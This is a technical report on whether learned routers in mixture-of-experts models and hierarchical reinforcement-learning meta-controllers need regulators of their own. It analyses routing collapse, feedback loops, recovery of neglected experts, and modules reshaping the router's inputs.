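# Do Learned Routers and Meta-Controllers Need Regulators of Their Own?

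## The argument that a learned regulator needs a regulator

Many machine-learning systems consist of several trained modules and a router, or gating network, that selects which modules run. In most current designs, the router learns during training along with the modules. Engineers build systems this way largely to save computation. A language model can have many modules but run only a few on each word, so it can grow without a matching increase in the computation needed to use it.

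A router can end up sending nearly everything to a few modules, so the rest learn very little. Designers therefore add a regulator, meaning any part or rule meant to keep influence balanced among the modules. Sometimes the router itself is the regulator. But a regulator that learns may go wrong in the same way the modules did, and may then need a regulator of its own. According to the regress argument, only a fixed, unlearned rule can end this chain.

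### Modules and routers

The best-known design of this kind is the mixture of experts, which dates from 1991. "Expert" is simply its word for a module. In a modern language model, a mixture-of-experts layer puts several parallel networks where an ordinary layer would have one. *RouterInterp* (2026) gives the standard form. The layer receives a vector $x$ that represents one token (a word or a piece of a word). The router multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, which yields one score $h_i(x)$ for each expert $E_i$. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

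$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp(h_i(x))}{\sum_j \exp(h_j(x))}$$

If three experts have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The router keeps only the $k$ experts with the largest weights, a step known as top-k selection, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

With $k = 1$, only the first of the three experts runs, and the layer multiplies its output by 0.67. The earliest versions ran every expert on every input, so they saved no computation.

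The router and the experts learn from the same error. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) trains both by gradient descent for $k = 1$. Gradient descent repeatedly nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, the number that measures the model's error. The router and the experts have different learning rates. The router's weights start at zero so that no expert has a head start, and random noise in the scores spreads the early inputs among the experts.

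An expert learns only from the inputs the router sends it, and the router can only compare the experts as they currently stand. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, because good routing depends on what the experts can do, which in turn depends on how inputs have been routed so far.

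A module's load is the share of inputs it receives. With eight experts and $k = 1$, equal load means each expert receives one eighth of the inputs.

### Meta-controllers

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward, has a counterpart to the router in its hierarchical versions, which split the agent into levels that work over different spans of time. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) compares the lower-level skills, which researchers often call options, to subroutines in a computer program.

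A meta-controller chooses subgoals for a lower controller to pursue. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes one that takes in the state of the environment, estimates how much reward each possible subgoal would lead to, and selects one. The lower controller then picks individual actions until it reaches the subgoal or runs out of time, after which the meta-controller selects again. Each of the meta-controller's choices therefore covers a long run of actions, whereas a router makes a new choice for every token. Both learn by comparing lower parts that are often still changing, which is what matters for the regress argument.

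### Collapse and capture

Two different failures can befall a router or meta-controller, and the regress argument tends to run them together.

Collapse is a state in which the router sends nearly everything to a few modules and the rest go unused or untrained. Rosenbaum and colleagues illustrate it with data points scattered along two straight lines and three modules that can each learn one line. One module happens to start closer to the data than the others, so the router prefers it. The module then gets more training, which makes the router prefer it more, until it is fitting a single line to both groups of points. *Dynamic Composition of Functions for Modular Learning* (Rosenbaum, 2020) notes that the random starting values of the router's own policy can set off the same process, even when no module starts closer to the data.

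*Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measures the failure in an emotion-recognition model with seven experts. For each input, it computes the entropy of the router's weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and converts this into an effective number of experts, which is 1 if a single expert has all the weight and 7 if all have equal weight. The effective number averaged 1.88 in one version of the model and 3.25 in a second version, in which one kind of input affects how the model handles another.

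However, that figure describes only single inputs, and collapse is about total load. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) points out that individual inputs can concentrate on different experts while total load stays balanced. For example, if there are four experts and four equally common kinds of input, and each kind goes wholly to its own expert, the effective number per input is 1, yet every expert carries a quarter of the load. This is specialisation, which designers usually hope for. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* also reports how many experts receive more than 1% of the samples, which is a closer measure of collapse in load.

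Some authors use "collapse" even more broadly. Rosenbaum and colleagues mention "option collapse", which covers both the case where only one option ever runs and the case where all the options do the same thing. Identical modules may share the load evenly, so the definition above doesn't cover them.

Capture occurs when a module shifts a regulator's decisions in its own favour and the shift is not explained by the module serving the whole system better. The word comes from the economics of regulation, where George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to obtain the regulation that suits them. Capture can occur in a trained system without anything like intent, if training pushes a module's parameters in a direction that shifts the router's choices in the module's favour.

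All three conditions matter. In the example of the two lines, the router favours the leading module because that module has the lowest error of the three at the time. The outcome is poor, but better service explains each choice, so this is collapse without capture. Capture without collapse could occur if a module's output feeds into the features that a later router reads. Training might shift that output until the router sends the easy half of the inputs to that module and the hard half to another, even though the other module would have done equally well on the easy half. Each module would still carry 50% of the load, so a monitor that tracks load would report a healthy system.

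A lopsided load can also have a harmless cause. In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (2017), a meta-controller had two experts, one clearly more reliable than the other. It learned to use the reliable one most of the time, except in a few cases where that expert took far more computation to run. A table of loads can therefore give grounds for suspecting collapse, but it cannot establish whether capture has taken place. Establishing that requires an intervention in which the module is altered while the rest of the system is held fixed, to see whether the router's choices change and whether the whole system performs better as a result.

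### The argument in steps

The regress argument has no single canonical source, and nobody appears to have set it out premise by premise. Researchers on modular networks describe pieces of it, such as the circular dependence between router and modules, and writers on AI alignment forums approach it when they discuss minds made of subagents. A fair reconstruction follows.

1. Modules that train together drift out of balance, so that a few of them take most of the inputs.
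2. The system therefore needs a regulator to keep influence spread among them.
3. A learned regulator is one more trained component, under pressures similar to those that unbalanced the modules.
4. A learned regulator therefore needs a regulator too.
5. The chain of regulators is therefore either endless or stops at something unlearned.

Since nobody can build an endless chain, a working system would have to contain the unlearned stopping point.

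That modules drift out of balance is an empirical claim, and as a general tendency it has good support. *RouterInterp* treats it as standard knowledge that models left alone tend to fall back on a few experts. But it is not a law. Chen and colleagues proved that, on data with a suitable cluster structure, experts trained by gradient descent each specialise in part of the data while the router learns to send them the right inputs. The trained mixture reaches nearly 100% accuracy where no single expert of the same type can pass 87.5%. Their loss contains no balancing term, although the noise in the router's scores and the equal step size for every expert probably help. Xu and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the experts' outputs train freely towards a common target. Routing there can stay concentrated for a long time, yet in the limit every expert keeps some positive weight. (The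 weight may be small. A limit of this kind rules out total exclusion and promises nothing about equal shares.)

The claim that imbalance makes a regulator necessary mixes fact with a judgement about goals, because it assumes that imbalance does harm. It often does, since untrained experts waste capacity. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, however, the version with more diverse routing was no more accurate than the collapsed one. Anyone who argues for a regulator on performance grounds therefore has to show in each case that imbalance reduces performance.

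A learned regulator is by definition a trained component, but whether it faces pressures similar to those on the components it regulates is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Rosenbaum built systems in which a learned dispatcher assigns each input to one of several subrouters, which then choose the modules. When he trained the dispatcher jointly with everything below it, training was at first unstable and results were poor. Later versions, in which the dispatcher worked from an encoding that preserves word order, did much better. In the best of them, the dispatcher relied mainly on about two of twenty possible clusters, yet the system still beat the baselines without routing.

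*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Google in which researchers trained a meta-controller to steer the internal activity of a sequence model. The sequence model had already learned to imitate agents navigating towards a series of coloured locations. When it was kept frozen, the meta-controller learned on its own when to switch from one subgoal to the next. When the two were trained together, the meta-controller mostly ended up making a single switch at the start of each sequence, and later reinforcement learning that used it almost never succeeded.

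This result counts against the regress argument because it shows that a learned controller can work without a regulator of its own. The meta-controller failed when it trained alongside the part it controlled, which may seem to support the argument, but the working version froze that part and added no regulator above the meta-controller. The tasks were small (a grid world and a simulated four-legged robot), and the failed version also lacked the separate pretraining phase, so freezing may not fully explain the improvement.

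The inference that every learned regulator needs another is conceptual, and it depends on an unstated assumption that the pressure stays strong enough to cause trouble at each new level. That assumption may be false. A regulator that adjusts one number, for example, has no set of modules to neglect, so it cannot collapse in the sense defined above, although a module could still capture it. The final step also leaves out two possibilities. Two learned parts could regulate each other, or the chain could stop at a learned part that happens to behave well.

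### What a designer can leave unlearned

Several things in a regulator could be the "something unlearned" in the conclusion. The table lists five, using a division that is new to this report.

| What stays fixed | Illustration | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|
| The assignment itself | A lookup table, drawn up before training, sends each word to a set expert | The experts |
| What the regulator reads | The designer lists the signals that reach a controller | The values those signals take, and the controller's response to them |
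| The quantity it measures | The share of tokens that each expert receives in a batch | Which tokens make up each share |
| The set point, or target value | One eighth of the load for each of eight experts | The routing that meets the target |
| The update law, by which adjustable values change | Raise an expert's score by 0.001 whenever its load is below target | The scores, which may move throughout training |

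Real designs usually fix some of these and leave the others free. *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (2017) describes an extreme way to take learning out of the assignment, in which a uniform policy selects each option with equal probability while the system learns the options. Even then, the learned options determine which of them best accounts for a given stretch of demonstrated behaviour, so part of the assignment still depends on training.

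*BriLLM-MetaPred* (2026), a language-model design with a learned controller, specifies that the controller reads a summary of the steps already executed. No gradient passes back through that summary, so training the controller cannot reshape the network it reads from. Training the network can still change what the summary contains, which leaves a possible route for capture. The design also includes override rules outside the controller's learned parameters.

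Nearly every learned router already has a fixed update law. In the procedure of Chen and colleagues, gradient descent at a set rate changes the router's weights at every step, but the rule itself stays the same. If that rule counts as the unlearned stopping point, the regress argument is trivially true of almost every router in use and gives designers no guidance. To make the argument a substantive claim about design, its proponents must specify which of the other four must also be fixed and why learning that one would be unsafe.

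## How a learned router comes to favour a few modules

The claim that modules drift out of balance depends on the feedback loop in the example of the two lines, where extra training made the favoured module even more favoured. How much this matters depends on how strong the loop is and whether a neglected module can recover.

### The feedback loop

Take a single input and let every expert run on it, so that the layer's output is the weighted sum $\sum_i p_i E_i$. Let $R$ be the output minus the target, and let the loss be half the squared length of $R$. The gradient of the loss with respect to expert $i$'s output is then

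$$p_i R$$

Gradient descent therefore corrects each expert in proportion to the weight the router gave it. In the earlier example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the first expert's updates are more than seven times as large as the third's.

The router's scores move as well. Let $g_i$ be the inner product of $E_i$ and $R$, which measures how fast the loss would rise if expert $i$ gained weight, and let $\bar g$ be the weighted average of these values. The score of expert $i$ changes at the rate

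$$p_i(\bar g - g_i)$$

so an expert gains score when its $g_i$ is below average. Each step an expert takes also lowers its own $g_i$, by an amount proportional to $p_i \lVert R \rVert^2$. An expert that leads in both weight and quality thus improves its standing faster than the others, which raises its score and lengthens its next step. Top-k selection makes the effect harsher, because an expert outside the top $k$ learns nothing at all from that input.

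In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) reported this behaviour in language and translation models with up to thousands of experts. Their router tended to end up giving large weights to the same few experts every time, which they attributed to the favoured experts training faster. They credited Eigen and colleagues with describing the same phenomenon in 2013.

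On a single input, the loop only makes the router prefer one expert. Load collapses onto a few experts overall only if that advantage carries over to other inputs. It often can, since the router applies the same weights to every input and an expert with more training may be better at most things. But if different inputs favour different experts early on, the same loop makes the experts specialise. Shazeer and colleagues found that the router's weights grew more varied as the experts specialised, in what they called a "virtuous cycle", and they needed no extra loss term to encourage it.

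One way to test whether unequal learning speed drives the loop is to remove it. Chen and colleagues divided each expert's gradient by its own length, so that every expert moved the same distance at each step, however few inputs it received. They proved that, without the loop, experts suited to the same kind of data receive almost equal amounts of it. They treat this rule as a simpler stand-in for Adam, a widely used optimiser that keeps the experts' learning speeds similar. Ordinary training may therefore already weaken the loop.

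The experiment divided the examples less evenly than the theorem suggests. In one run with eight experts and 16,000 examples in four clusters, each expert began with about 2,000 examples. By the end, four experts handled about 4,000 each, one cluster apiece, and the other four handled none, possibly because the random noise in the router's scores ranged only from 0 to 1. Once an expert's score is more than 1 below the top score on every input, the noise cannot route any input to it, and an expert with no inputs has no gradient to rescale. Accuracy was still 100%, because the data needed only four experts.

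### Collapse in small modular networks

Earlier work on small networks measured how much a learned router loses on tasks where the right division of labour was known. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie extended the analysis of Rosenbaum and colleagues in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022). They built artificial tasks out of several rules, where one rule might add two numbers and another multiply them, and labelled each example with the rule that applied. The modular networks had as many modules as there were rules, so perfect specialisation meant one module per rule.

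In one trained network with four rules and four modules, one module never activated and another handled two rules. The researchers then compared four designs across many tasks and counted how often each performed best.

| Design | What decides which module acts | Share of experiments in which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment set by hand | The rule label, matched to a module in advance | 61.4% |
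| Router that reads only the label | Training | 20.5% |
| Router that reads the label and the data | Training | 7.3% |
| One large network | Nothing, as there are no separate modules | 10.8% |

The router in the second row had all the information it needed and only had to learn to match each label to a different module, but it still did worse than the hand-set assignment most of the time. This supports the idea that training a router and its modules together is hard in itself. The router in the third row differed only in also receiving the data as input, and it did worse still, so a router's inputs affect how well it divides the work.

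These counts show how often a design won, not by how much. Mittal and colleagues found that specialisation helped a lot on tasks with many rules but little on tasks with few. Even the router that did worst in the four-way comparison beat the single large network in 59.6% of head-to-head comparisons. The researchers could set the assignment by hand only because they had written the rules themselves, which nobody can do for ordinary text.

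### A threshold for losing balance

Other effects can keep a feedback loop from running away. Many training procedures, for example, steadily shrink a router's parameters towards zero. In *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, Kiselev (2026) studies how reinforcement and decay counteract each other in the simplest possible case.

The model has two experts, each with a score. At every step, the router picks one expert at random, with probabilities given by the softmax. The score of the chosen expert goes up by a small amount proportional to $a$, the reinforcement strength, and both scores shrink in proportion to $\gamma$, the decay rate. A temperature $T$ sets how sharply the softmax reacts to a gap between the scores, with a lower temperature giving a sharper preference. When the steps are small, the gap $y$ between the two scores (a different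 $y$ from the layer's output) follows

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a \tanh\frac{y}{2T} - \gamma y + h$$

The term $\tanh(y/2T)$ equals the difference between the two experts' shares of the load, so the busier expert gains score faster. Decay pulls the gap in scores back towards zero, and a constant bias $h$ may push it in one direction.

Without a bias, equal load is always an equilibrium, but it is not always stable. When the gap is very small, $\tanh(y/2T)$ is close to $y/2T$, so the gap grows at the rate $a/2T - \gamma$. If $a$ is less than $2\gamma T$, this rate is negative and the experts return to equal load. Above that threshold, any small lead grows until the system settles into one of two lopsided states, each favouring a different expert.

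If $\gamma = 0.1$ and $T = 1$, the threshold is 0.2. With $a = 0.3$, a small gap at first grows by about 5% per unit of time. It stops growing at $y \approx 2.58$, where $0.3\tanh(y/2) = 0.1y$. At that gap, the softmax sends about 93% of the load to one expert and 7% to the other. The two experts are identical in this example, so the larger load goes to whichever one was ahead at the start.

Now add a bias against the leading expert and increase it slowly. The leader's share falls gradually to about 79%. Its favoured state then disappears, and the load jumps to about 4% for the old leader and 96% for its rival. The bias at which this happens is

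$$H = 2\gamma T(\sinh q \cosh q - q), \qquad \cosh^2 q = \frac{a}{2\gamma T}$$

which comes to about 0.042 here. Taking the bias away afterwards doesn't restore the original leader, whose share recovers only to 7%. To put it back in front takes a bias of 0.042 in the other direction. The load at a given bias thus depends on the system's history, a property known as hysteresis. It means that the cause of an imbalance can vanish while the imbalance stays.

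For $N$ experts, Kiselev shows that equal load becomes unstable when $a$ exceeds $N\gamma T$. With eight experts and the same decay and temperature as before, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The higher threshold protects the system only against small departures from balance. At $a = 0.5$, well below the threshold, his equations for eight experts also have a stable state in which one expert takes about 94% of the load. The system would reach that state if one expert gained a big enough early lead.

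The model's main weakness is that Kiselev postulates its reinforcement rule rather than deriving it from the training of a real network. Under this rule, an expert's score goes up whenever the router picks it, regardless of how well it did. Under gradient descent, as the equations above show, the score goes up only when the expert beats the weighted average, and the changes shrink as the error shrinks. A real network therefore has no constant $a$ to compare with the threshold. The model shows that softmax routing with positive feedback can make collapse abrupt and hard to reverse, but it can't predict when a given network will collapse.

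Kiselev also trained small networks. In the first, two experts that could each fit only a straight line had to fit a curve with two nearly straight pieces. When the imposed bias was small, the router learned to split the inputs near the right place and used both experts. It collapsed to a single expert only when the bias was large, and the error then rose. So in a task that rewarded dividing the work, the feedback loop alone wasn't enough to cause collapse.

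A version that ran only one expert per input was more fragile, and nearly all of its load quickly moved to one expert as the bias changed. Kiselev notes that such routers can fall into regions where the unused expert receives no inputs and recovery becomes much harder, which the smooth equation doesn't capture. In a third experiment, on small images of handwritten digits, a stronger bias made the load more uneven and lowered test accuracy, while adding a load-balancing term to the loss reduced both effects. The experts were deliberately tiny, because a larger expert could do the whole task alone and collapse would then hardly affect accuracy.

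### How long a neglected expert stays neglected

Xu and colleagues start from gradient descent on a loss, using the equations at the start of this section, so they don't need to assume a reinforcement rule. They first show that when the experts no longer learn, the router tends to concentrate on the smallest group of experts whose mixture can come closest to the target. In one example, three experts output the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target is (0.35, −0.20). The best mixture gives 65% of the weight to the first expert, 35% to the second and none to the third. In a simulation that started with equal weights, the third expert's weight fell to about 0.2%.

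That outcome is sensible because the third expert has nothing to contribute, but it is not guaranteed from every starting point. In the same example, 22 of 600 random starts had not reached it when the simulation ended.

In the simplified model mentioned earlier, the experts learn too, and every expert keeps some weight in the limit. The router and the experts learn only from the error, which shrinks exponentially for any positive expert learning rate. The router's scores therefore change by only a finite total amount, and finite scores never reduce a weight to zero. If the experts learn slowly, routing first approaches the same lopsided state as before and only later settles at a point where all the experts take part, so concentration halfway through training need not be permanent.

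Xu and colleagues also give a formula for a worst-case lower bound on each expert's weight. For two experts that start with equal weight and learn as fast as the router, with an initial error of 1 and initial expert outputs of size 1, the bound is only about six millionths of the total weight, though the actual weight may be far higher. The proof assumes that every expert runs on every input, so the bound doesn't apply to top-k selection, where an expert can get no gradient at all.

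Even where a neglected expert can recover, it may take a long time. The cause is the softmax, which reacts weakly to changes in the score of an expert with little weight. This weakness enters twice. It reduces the gradient that reaches the expert's score, and it then reduces the effect of the new score on the expert's weight. In mathematical terms, the softmax Jacobian, the matrix that describes these sensitivities, appears squared. For two experts, the weight $p$ of the neglected one follows

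$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,\Delta g$$

where $\Delta g$ is its advantage over the other expert. At a weight of 1%, it moves about 640 times more slowly than it would at 50% with the same advantage. If $\Delta g$ stays at 1, the climb from 1% to 5% takes about 42 units of time, and the climb from 0.1% to 5% takes about 494. An expert can be clearly better than its rival and still wait a long time for the router to use it.

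With three or more experts, recovery can be much faster. If the experts with the most weight are also the ones doing worst, their scores fall, and the neglected expert gains weight even though its own score hardly changes. The general equation for its weight $x$ is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)^2\,\Gamma$$

where $\Gamma$ combines that effect with the expert's own advantage. If $\Gamma$ stays clear of zero, the recovery time grows with the logarithm of $1/x_0$, where $x_0$ is the starting weight, so an expert that starts ten times lower needs only a fixed amount of extra time. If $\Gamma$ shrinks in proportion to $x^\alpha$ for some positive $\alpha$, the recovery time grows as $x_0^{-\alpha}$. The two-expert case has $\alpha = 1$, so there a tenfold lower start means roughly a tenfold longer wait. These results require $\Gamma$ to follow the same pattern for the whole climb, and Xu and colleagues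 leave its measurement in ordinary training to future work.

They did test recovery in a small Transformer, the standard type of language model. It had six layers with eight experts each, used two experts per token, and was trained on news text without load balancing. After about 30,000 steps, they held down the weight of one expert in each of the four middle layers for 1,024 steps and then released it. They counted an expert as recovered when its average weight reached 5% in two consecutive checks. Within another 1,024 steps, the expert had recovered in 24 of 32 cases. In a second setting, which capped the number of tokens an expert could accept, it recovered in 29 of 32.

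The researchers ran a further experiment to find out what drives recovery. They set the neglected expert's starting weight to 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 4% and trained two copies of the model on identical data. They trained one copy normally. In the other, they averaged part of the router's gradient between the neglected expert and a leading expert, so that the router could no longer learn from one class of news text to distinguish the two.

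| Setting | Average steps to recovery, normal training | Average steps, altered gradient | Difference (95% interval) | Share recovered, normal and altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap on tokens, 16 paired runs | 796.25 | 840.50 | 44.25 (31.25 to 57.50) | 44.5% and 35.9% |
| Cap on tokens, 8 paired runs | 810.50 | 869.50 | 59.00 (39.50 to 81.00) | 40.6% and 32.0% |

(The averages count an expert that never recovered as taking 1,024 steps.)

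The small but consistent delay indicates that recovery depends partly on the router learning which inputs suit the neglected expert. In normal training without a cap, 85.9% of experts that started at a weight of 4% recovered, against 10.9% of those that started at 0.5%. Part of that gap arises because the experts that started at 4% were already closer to the 5% line.

The experiments are limited evidence about collapse for two reasons. The researchers imposed the neglect, so the results concern recovery and not how imbalance arises. A weight of 5% is also less than half of an equal share among eight experts, so a "recovered" expert may still be well behind the others. Even so, many neglected experts regained weight with no regulator acting on the router, which would be unexpected under Kiselev's picture of a locked-in imbalance.

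### Routers that choose among other things

Some researchers suspect that concentration occurs much more generally in learned routing. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (Balasubramanian, 2026) uses "router" for any part of a network that scores a set of sources and mixes them according to the scores. Attention, which a Transformer uses to combine information from earlier words, is a router in this sense, as are parts of many other networks.

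He first measured attention in nine Transformers and then tested four other kinds of router:

- graph attention, which mixes information from neighbouring points in a network;
- Mamba, which reads a sequence step by step and uses a learned gate to decide how much each token adds to its memory;
- RWKV, another step-by-step design, in which older tokens fade at a learned rate;
- attention residuals, which mix the outputs of earlier layers.

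The signature he looked for had several parts. Routing concentrates on a few sources, the representations that the router handles shrink into fewer dimensions, and their lengths become uneven. Concentration appeared in all these designs, though its strength varied. At its peak, the top source took between 57% and 78% of the weight in the Transformers, but only about 22% to 31% in Mamba and RWKV. In the attention residuals, the top source took 64% on average, where equal weights would have given it about 25%. (The uneven lengths could not appear in that design, because it gives all the sources it scores the same length. Balasubramanian concludes that unevenness is not what causes concentration.)

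He used several interventions to test what causes the concentration. When he replaced Mamba's gate with its average value, so that it no longer responded to the input, the concentration disappeared. When he made RWKV's memory fade so fast that only the latest token counted, the top source's share stayed at 1.5% in every layer. With no fading, concentration passed his threshold 17% of the way through the network's layers, compared with 50% under the learned rate. When he almost eliminated the weight on the most recent source in the attention residuals, weight moved to other sources and the top share rose slightly, to 68%. On all three graphs he tried, a graph attention network lost more dimensions than a similar network that averages neighbours by a fixed rule.

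These interventions show that the concentration comes from the routing mechanism. They don't show that a learned router has to concentrate, since any router that can no longer distinguish its sources will also stop favouring one. Concentration was not consistently harmful or consistently useful. On one of the graphs, the fixed rule was more accurate than learned attention.

The bigger problem for the regress argument is that these routers mostly choose among words, graph points or layer outputs, rather than among modules that compete for training. Attention doesn't improve a word by selecting it. Balasubramanian therefore did not measure the rich-get-richer loop, and he explains his results by how the routers compare sources. He says the same mechanism should appear in expert routing, but he leaves that test to future work. Despite its title, the paper is at most indirect evidence that routers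 neglect experts.

### How far "learned arbiters collapse" holds

The premise does not hold in general, because routers can learn a good division of labour without a balancing term, and a neglected expert can regain weight through ordinary training. But collapse is a real risk when experts learn in proportion to how often the router picks them, an early lead on some inputs makes the router favour an expert on many others, and unselected experts receive no gradient. Sparse mixture-of-experts models can meet all three conditions, although the optimiser may weaken the first by evening out the experts' learning speeds, and varied data may weaken the second. Evidence from large models is hard to interpret because their designers normally add load balancing from the start, so we rarely see how an unregulated router would behave.

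Whether this causes harm also depends on the system. Chen and colleagues' network performed no worse when half its experts went idle, but Kiselev's tiny digit classifiers lost accuracy because neither expert could do the task alone.

The loop runs between a router and modules that learn from being chosen, which also matters for the regress argument. A regulator placed above the router is subject to the same loop only if its decisions determine how much training the parts below it receive. A learned controller that only sets the router's temperature has no competing parts to choose among. It might set the temperature badly, and that could cause the router to collapse, but the controller's failure would need a different explanation. So the finding that routers collapse does not yet show that their regulators do too.

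## How modules come to steer the router that governs them

The feedback loop can produce collapse without capture. Capture requires a module to shift the router's decisions in its favour for reasons other than better service. A module could do this by changing what the router reads or by affecting the signal that trains the router. A router may also be biased towards one module whatever the input, which can look like capture from outside even if the module did not cause it.

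### Experts that reshape what the router reads

In many designs, the router and the experts read the same hidden representation, which earlier layers compute from the input. If those layers are still training, part of their gradient passes through the experts, so an expert can change the representation the router reads.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters*, studied this in models that forecast time series such as weather readings and electricity use. They used MOMENT, a network pretrained on many kinds of time series, as the shared backbone for five experts. Each expert turned MOMENT's representation of the last 512 time steps into a forecast of the next 96. The experts condensed the representation in different ways, such as taking its average or maximum. A router took the average of the same representation as input and weighted the experts. The training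 loss included a mild load-balancing term.

The researchers then let the last two or the last four of MOMENT's eight blocks train along with the router and the experts, which gave 12 configurations over six datasets. With five experts, the entropy of the router's weights is at most 1.609. It averaged 0.000 in seven of the configurations and stayed below 0.55 in the other five. In one run logged step by step, entropy fell from 0.51 to zero in about 40 steps. By step 30, the gradients of four experts had dropped to less than a tenth of those of the expert the router favoured.

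To explain the speed, Phan and colleagues analyse a small model with two experts. The backbone is a matrix $A$ that turns an input $x$ into a representation $h = Ax$. The router gives the first expert the weight $p = \sigma(w^\top h)$, where $w$ is the router's weight vector and $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. If the experts' losses are $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, the total loss is

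$$\ell = p\,\ell_1 + (1-p)\,\ell_2$$

A change in $h$ affects this loss in two ways. It changes each expert's own loss, and it changes $p$, at the rate $p(1-p)\,w$. Since $h = Ax$, the gradient for the backbone is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A} = p\,\frac{\partial \ell_1}{\partial h}x^\top + (1-p)\,\frac{\partial \ell_2}{\partial h}x^\top + (\ell_1-\ell_2)\,p(1-p)\,w x^\top$$

The first two terms adapt the backbone to each expert in proportion to that expert's weight. At $p = 0.9$, the first expert influences the backbone nine times as strongly as the second, other things being equal.

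The last term acts on the routing itself. Suppose that the first expert has the lower loss. A gradient step of size $\eta$ then changes $A$ so that the router's score for that expert, on the same input, rises by

$$\eta\,(\ell_2-\ell_1)\,p(1-p)\,\lVert w\rVert^2\lVert x\rVert^2$$

With losses of 1.0 and 1.2, $p = 0.6$, $\eta = 0.1$, and vectors of length 1, the score rises by 0.0048, in addition to the rise from training $w$. The representation therefore drifts in the direction that makes the router favour the current leader.

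If the router reads the raw input $x$ instead of $h$, then $p$ no longer depends on $A$, and the last term vanishes. The researchers' fix is therefore raw routing, in which a separate router with 853 parameters reads the original time series while the experts still read the backbone's representation.

Blocking the router's gradient before it reaches the backbone would also remove the last term, but the experts' gradients would still change the representation that the router takes as input. BriLLM-MetaPred's controller has this weakness. Raw routing avoids it because nothing trainable lies between the data and the router.

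However, the experiments are better evidence for the fix than the algebra, which does not quite prove that raw routing ends the feedback loop. To show that the leader's loss falls faster than its rival's, Phan and colleagues drop the last term as small and rely on the first, but when they argue for the fix, they say that the runaway depends on the last term. Even with a raw-input router, a trainable backbone would adapt mostly to the favoured expert. The router could then learn to prefer that expert because its loss had fallen.

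### Missing information and the feedback loop

The researchers also found a cause in how MOMENT normalizes its input, separate from one expert's influence. MOMENT subtracts each window's mean and divides by its spread before processing the data, so a quiet week and a volatile week can look alike. If the best expert depends on volatility, a router that uses the result lacks the information to choose that expert.

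Let $X$ be the raw window, $S$ its shape after rescaling, $M$ and $\Sigma$ its mean and spread, and $E$ the expert that a router chooses. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells about another, the loss is

$$I(X;E) - I(S;E) = I(M,\Sigma;E \mid S)$$

The right-hand side is what the mean and spread would add once the shape is known. When Phan and colleagues switched off the rescaling and trained the last four blocks, entropy on three datasets recovered to between 0.66 and 1.32, and the forecasting error fell by 50% to 62%.

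They conclude that rescaling is the cause of the collapse, but their own control experiment on image classification suggests that the two causes can work separately.

| Image model | Backbone | Rescaling | Router entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Trained | None | 0.184 | 92.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Trained | Yes | 1.475 | 91.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | Frozen | Yes | 0.000 | 95.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | Frozen | None | 0.494 | 95.8% |

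ResNet-18 collapsed without rescaling, which fits a feedback loop through the trainable backbone, though the result varied a lot among the three runs. ViT-B/16 collapsed with a frozen backbone, which the experts could not have changed. Neither collapse affected accuracy much.

Missing information can also do harm without any collapse. In another test on frozen MOMENT, the separate router read a rescaled copy of the raw series. It still spread its weights widely, but the forecasting error was 60% to 89% higher than when it read the raw series itself.

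This helps explain why the usual remedies for collapse reduced error so little. Phan and colleagues tested stronger load-balancing penalties, a penalty on large router scores, and other changes to training in 720 runs, including the baseline. The best remedy lowered the average squared error by 10.9%, from 1.654 to 1.473, while the raw-input design reached 0.540. (The paper describes the 10.9% as a share of the gap between the two designs, but by its own figures the remedy closed about 16% of that gap.) The same remedy cut the proportion of runs with entropy below 0.3 from 77% to 5%, so it largely cured the collapse. Most of the error remained because a router can spread inputs more evenly without matching them to the experts that suit them.

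### How far the fix goes

Raw routing kept entropy between 0.93 and 1.57, including in runs that trained part of the backbone. It beat the best single expert in all 54 comparisons, with errors 26% to 79% lower.

A more direct test replaced only the router, using one that reads the raw series, and left the experts and training procedure unchanged. With four trainable blocks on one dataset, entropy rose from 0.00 to 1.56 and the error fell from 1.123 to 0.431. The new router was also a small convolutional network instead of a single linear layer, so the input was not the only change.

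Training the backbone was still unsafe when the router read the raw series. On another dataset, this system's error rose from 0.788 with a frozen backbone to 1.745 with four trainable blocks, although the router still used several experts. Training the backbone can evidently increase error in ways that don't involve the router.

The study is a preprint, and its main results come from a small forecasting model. A simple linear forecaster with 49,000 parameters, trained from scratch, beat the repaired system on all three datasets in the main comparison (on one, its error was 0.416, compared with 0.680 for the repaired system). Routers in large language models take in representations shaped by many trained layers, so modules can influence those routers in the same way, but these experiments can't show how strong that influence is.

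This is the closest case to capture in the router literature covered here. The collapse favours one expert, whose gradients help reshape the router's input. But in the two-expert model, the router shifts towards an expert only while that expert has the lower loss, so the expert's better performance at the time may explain each shift, even if the final system is worse.

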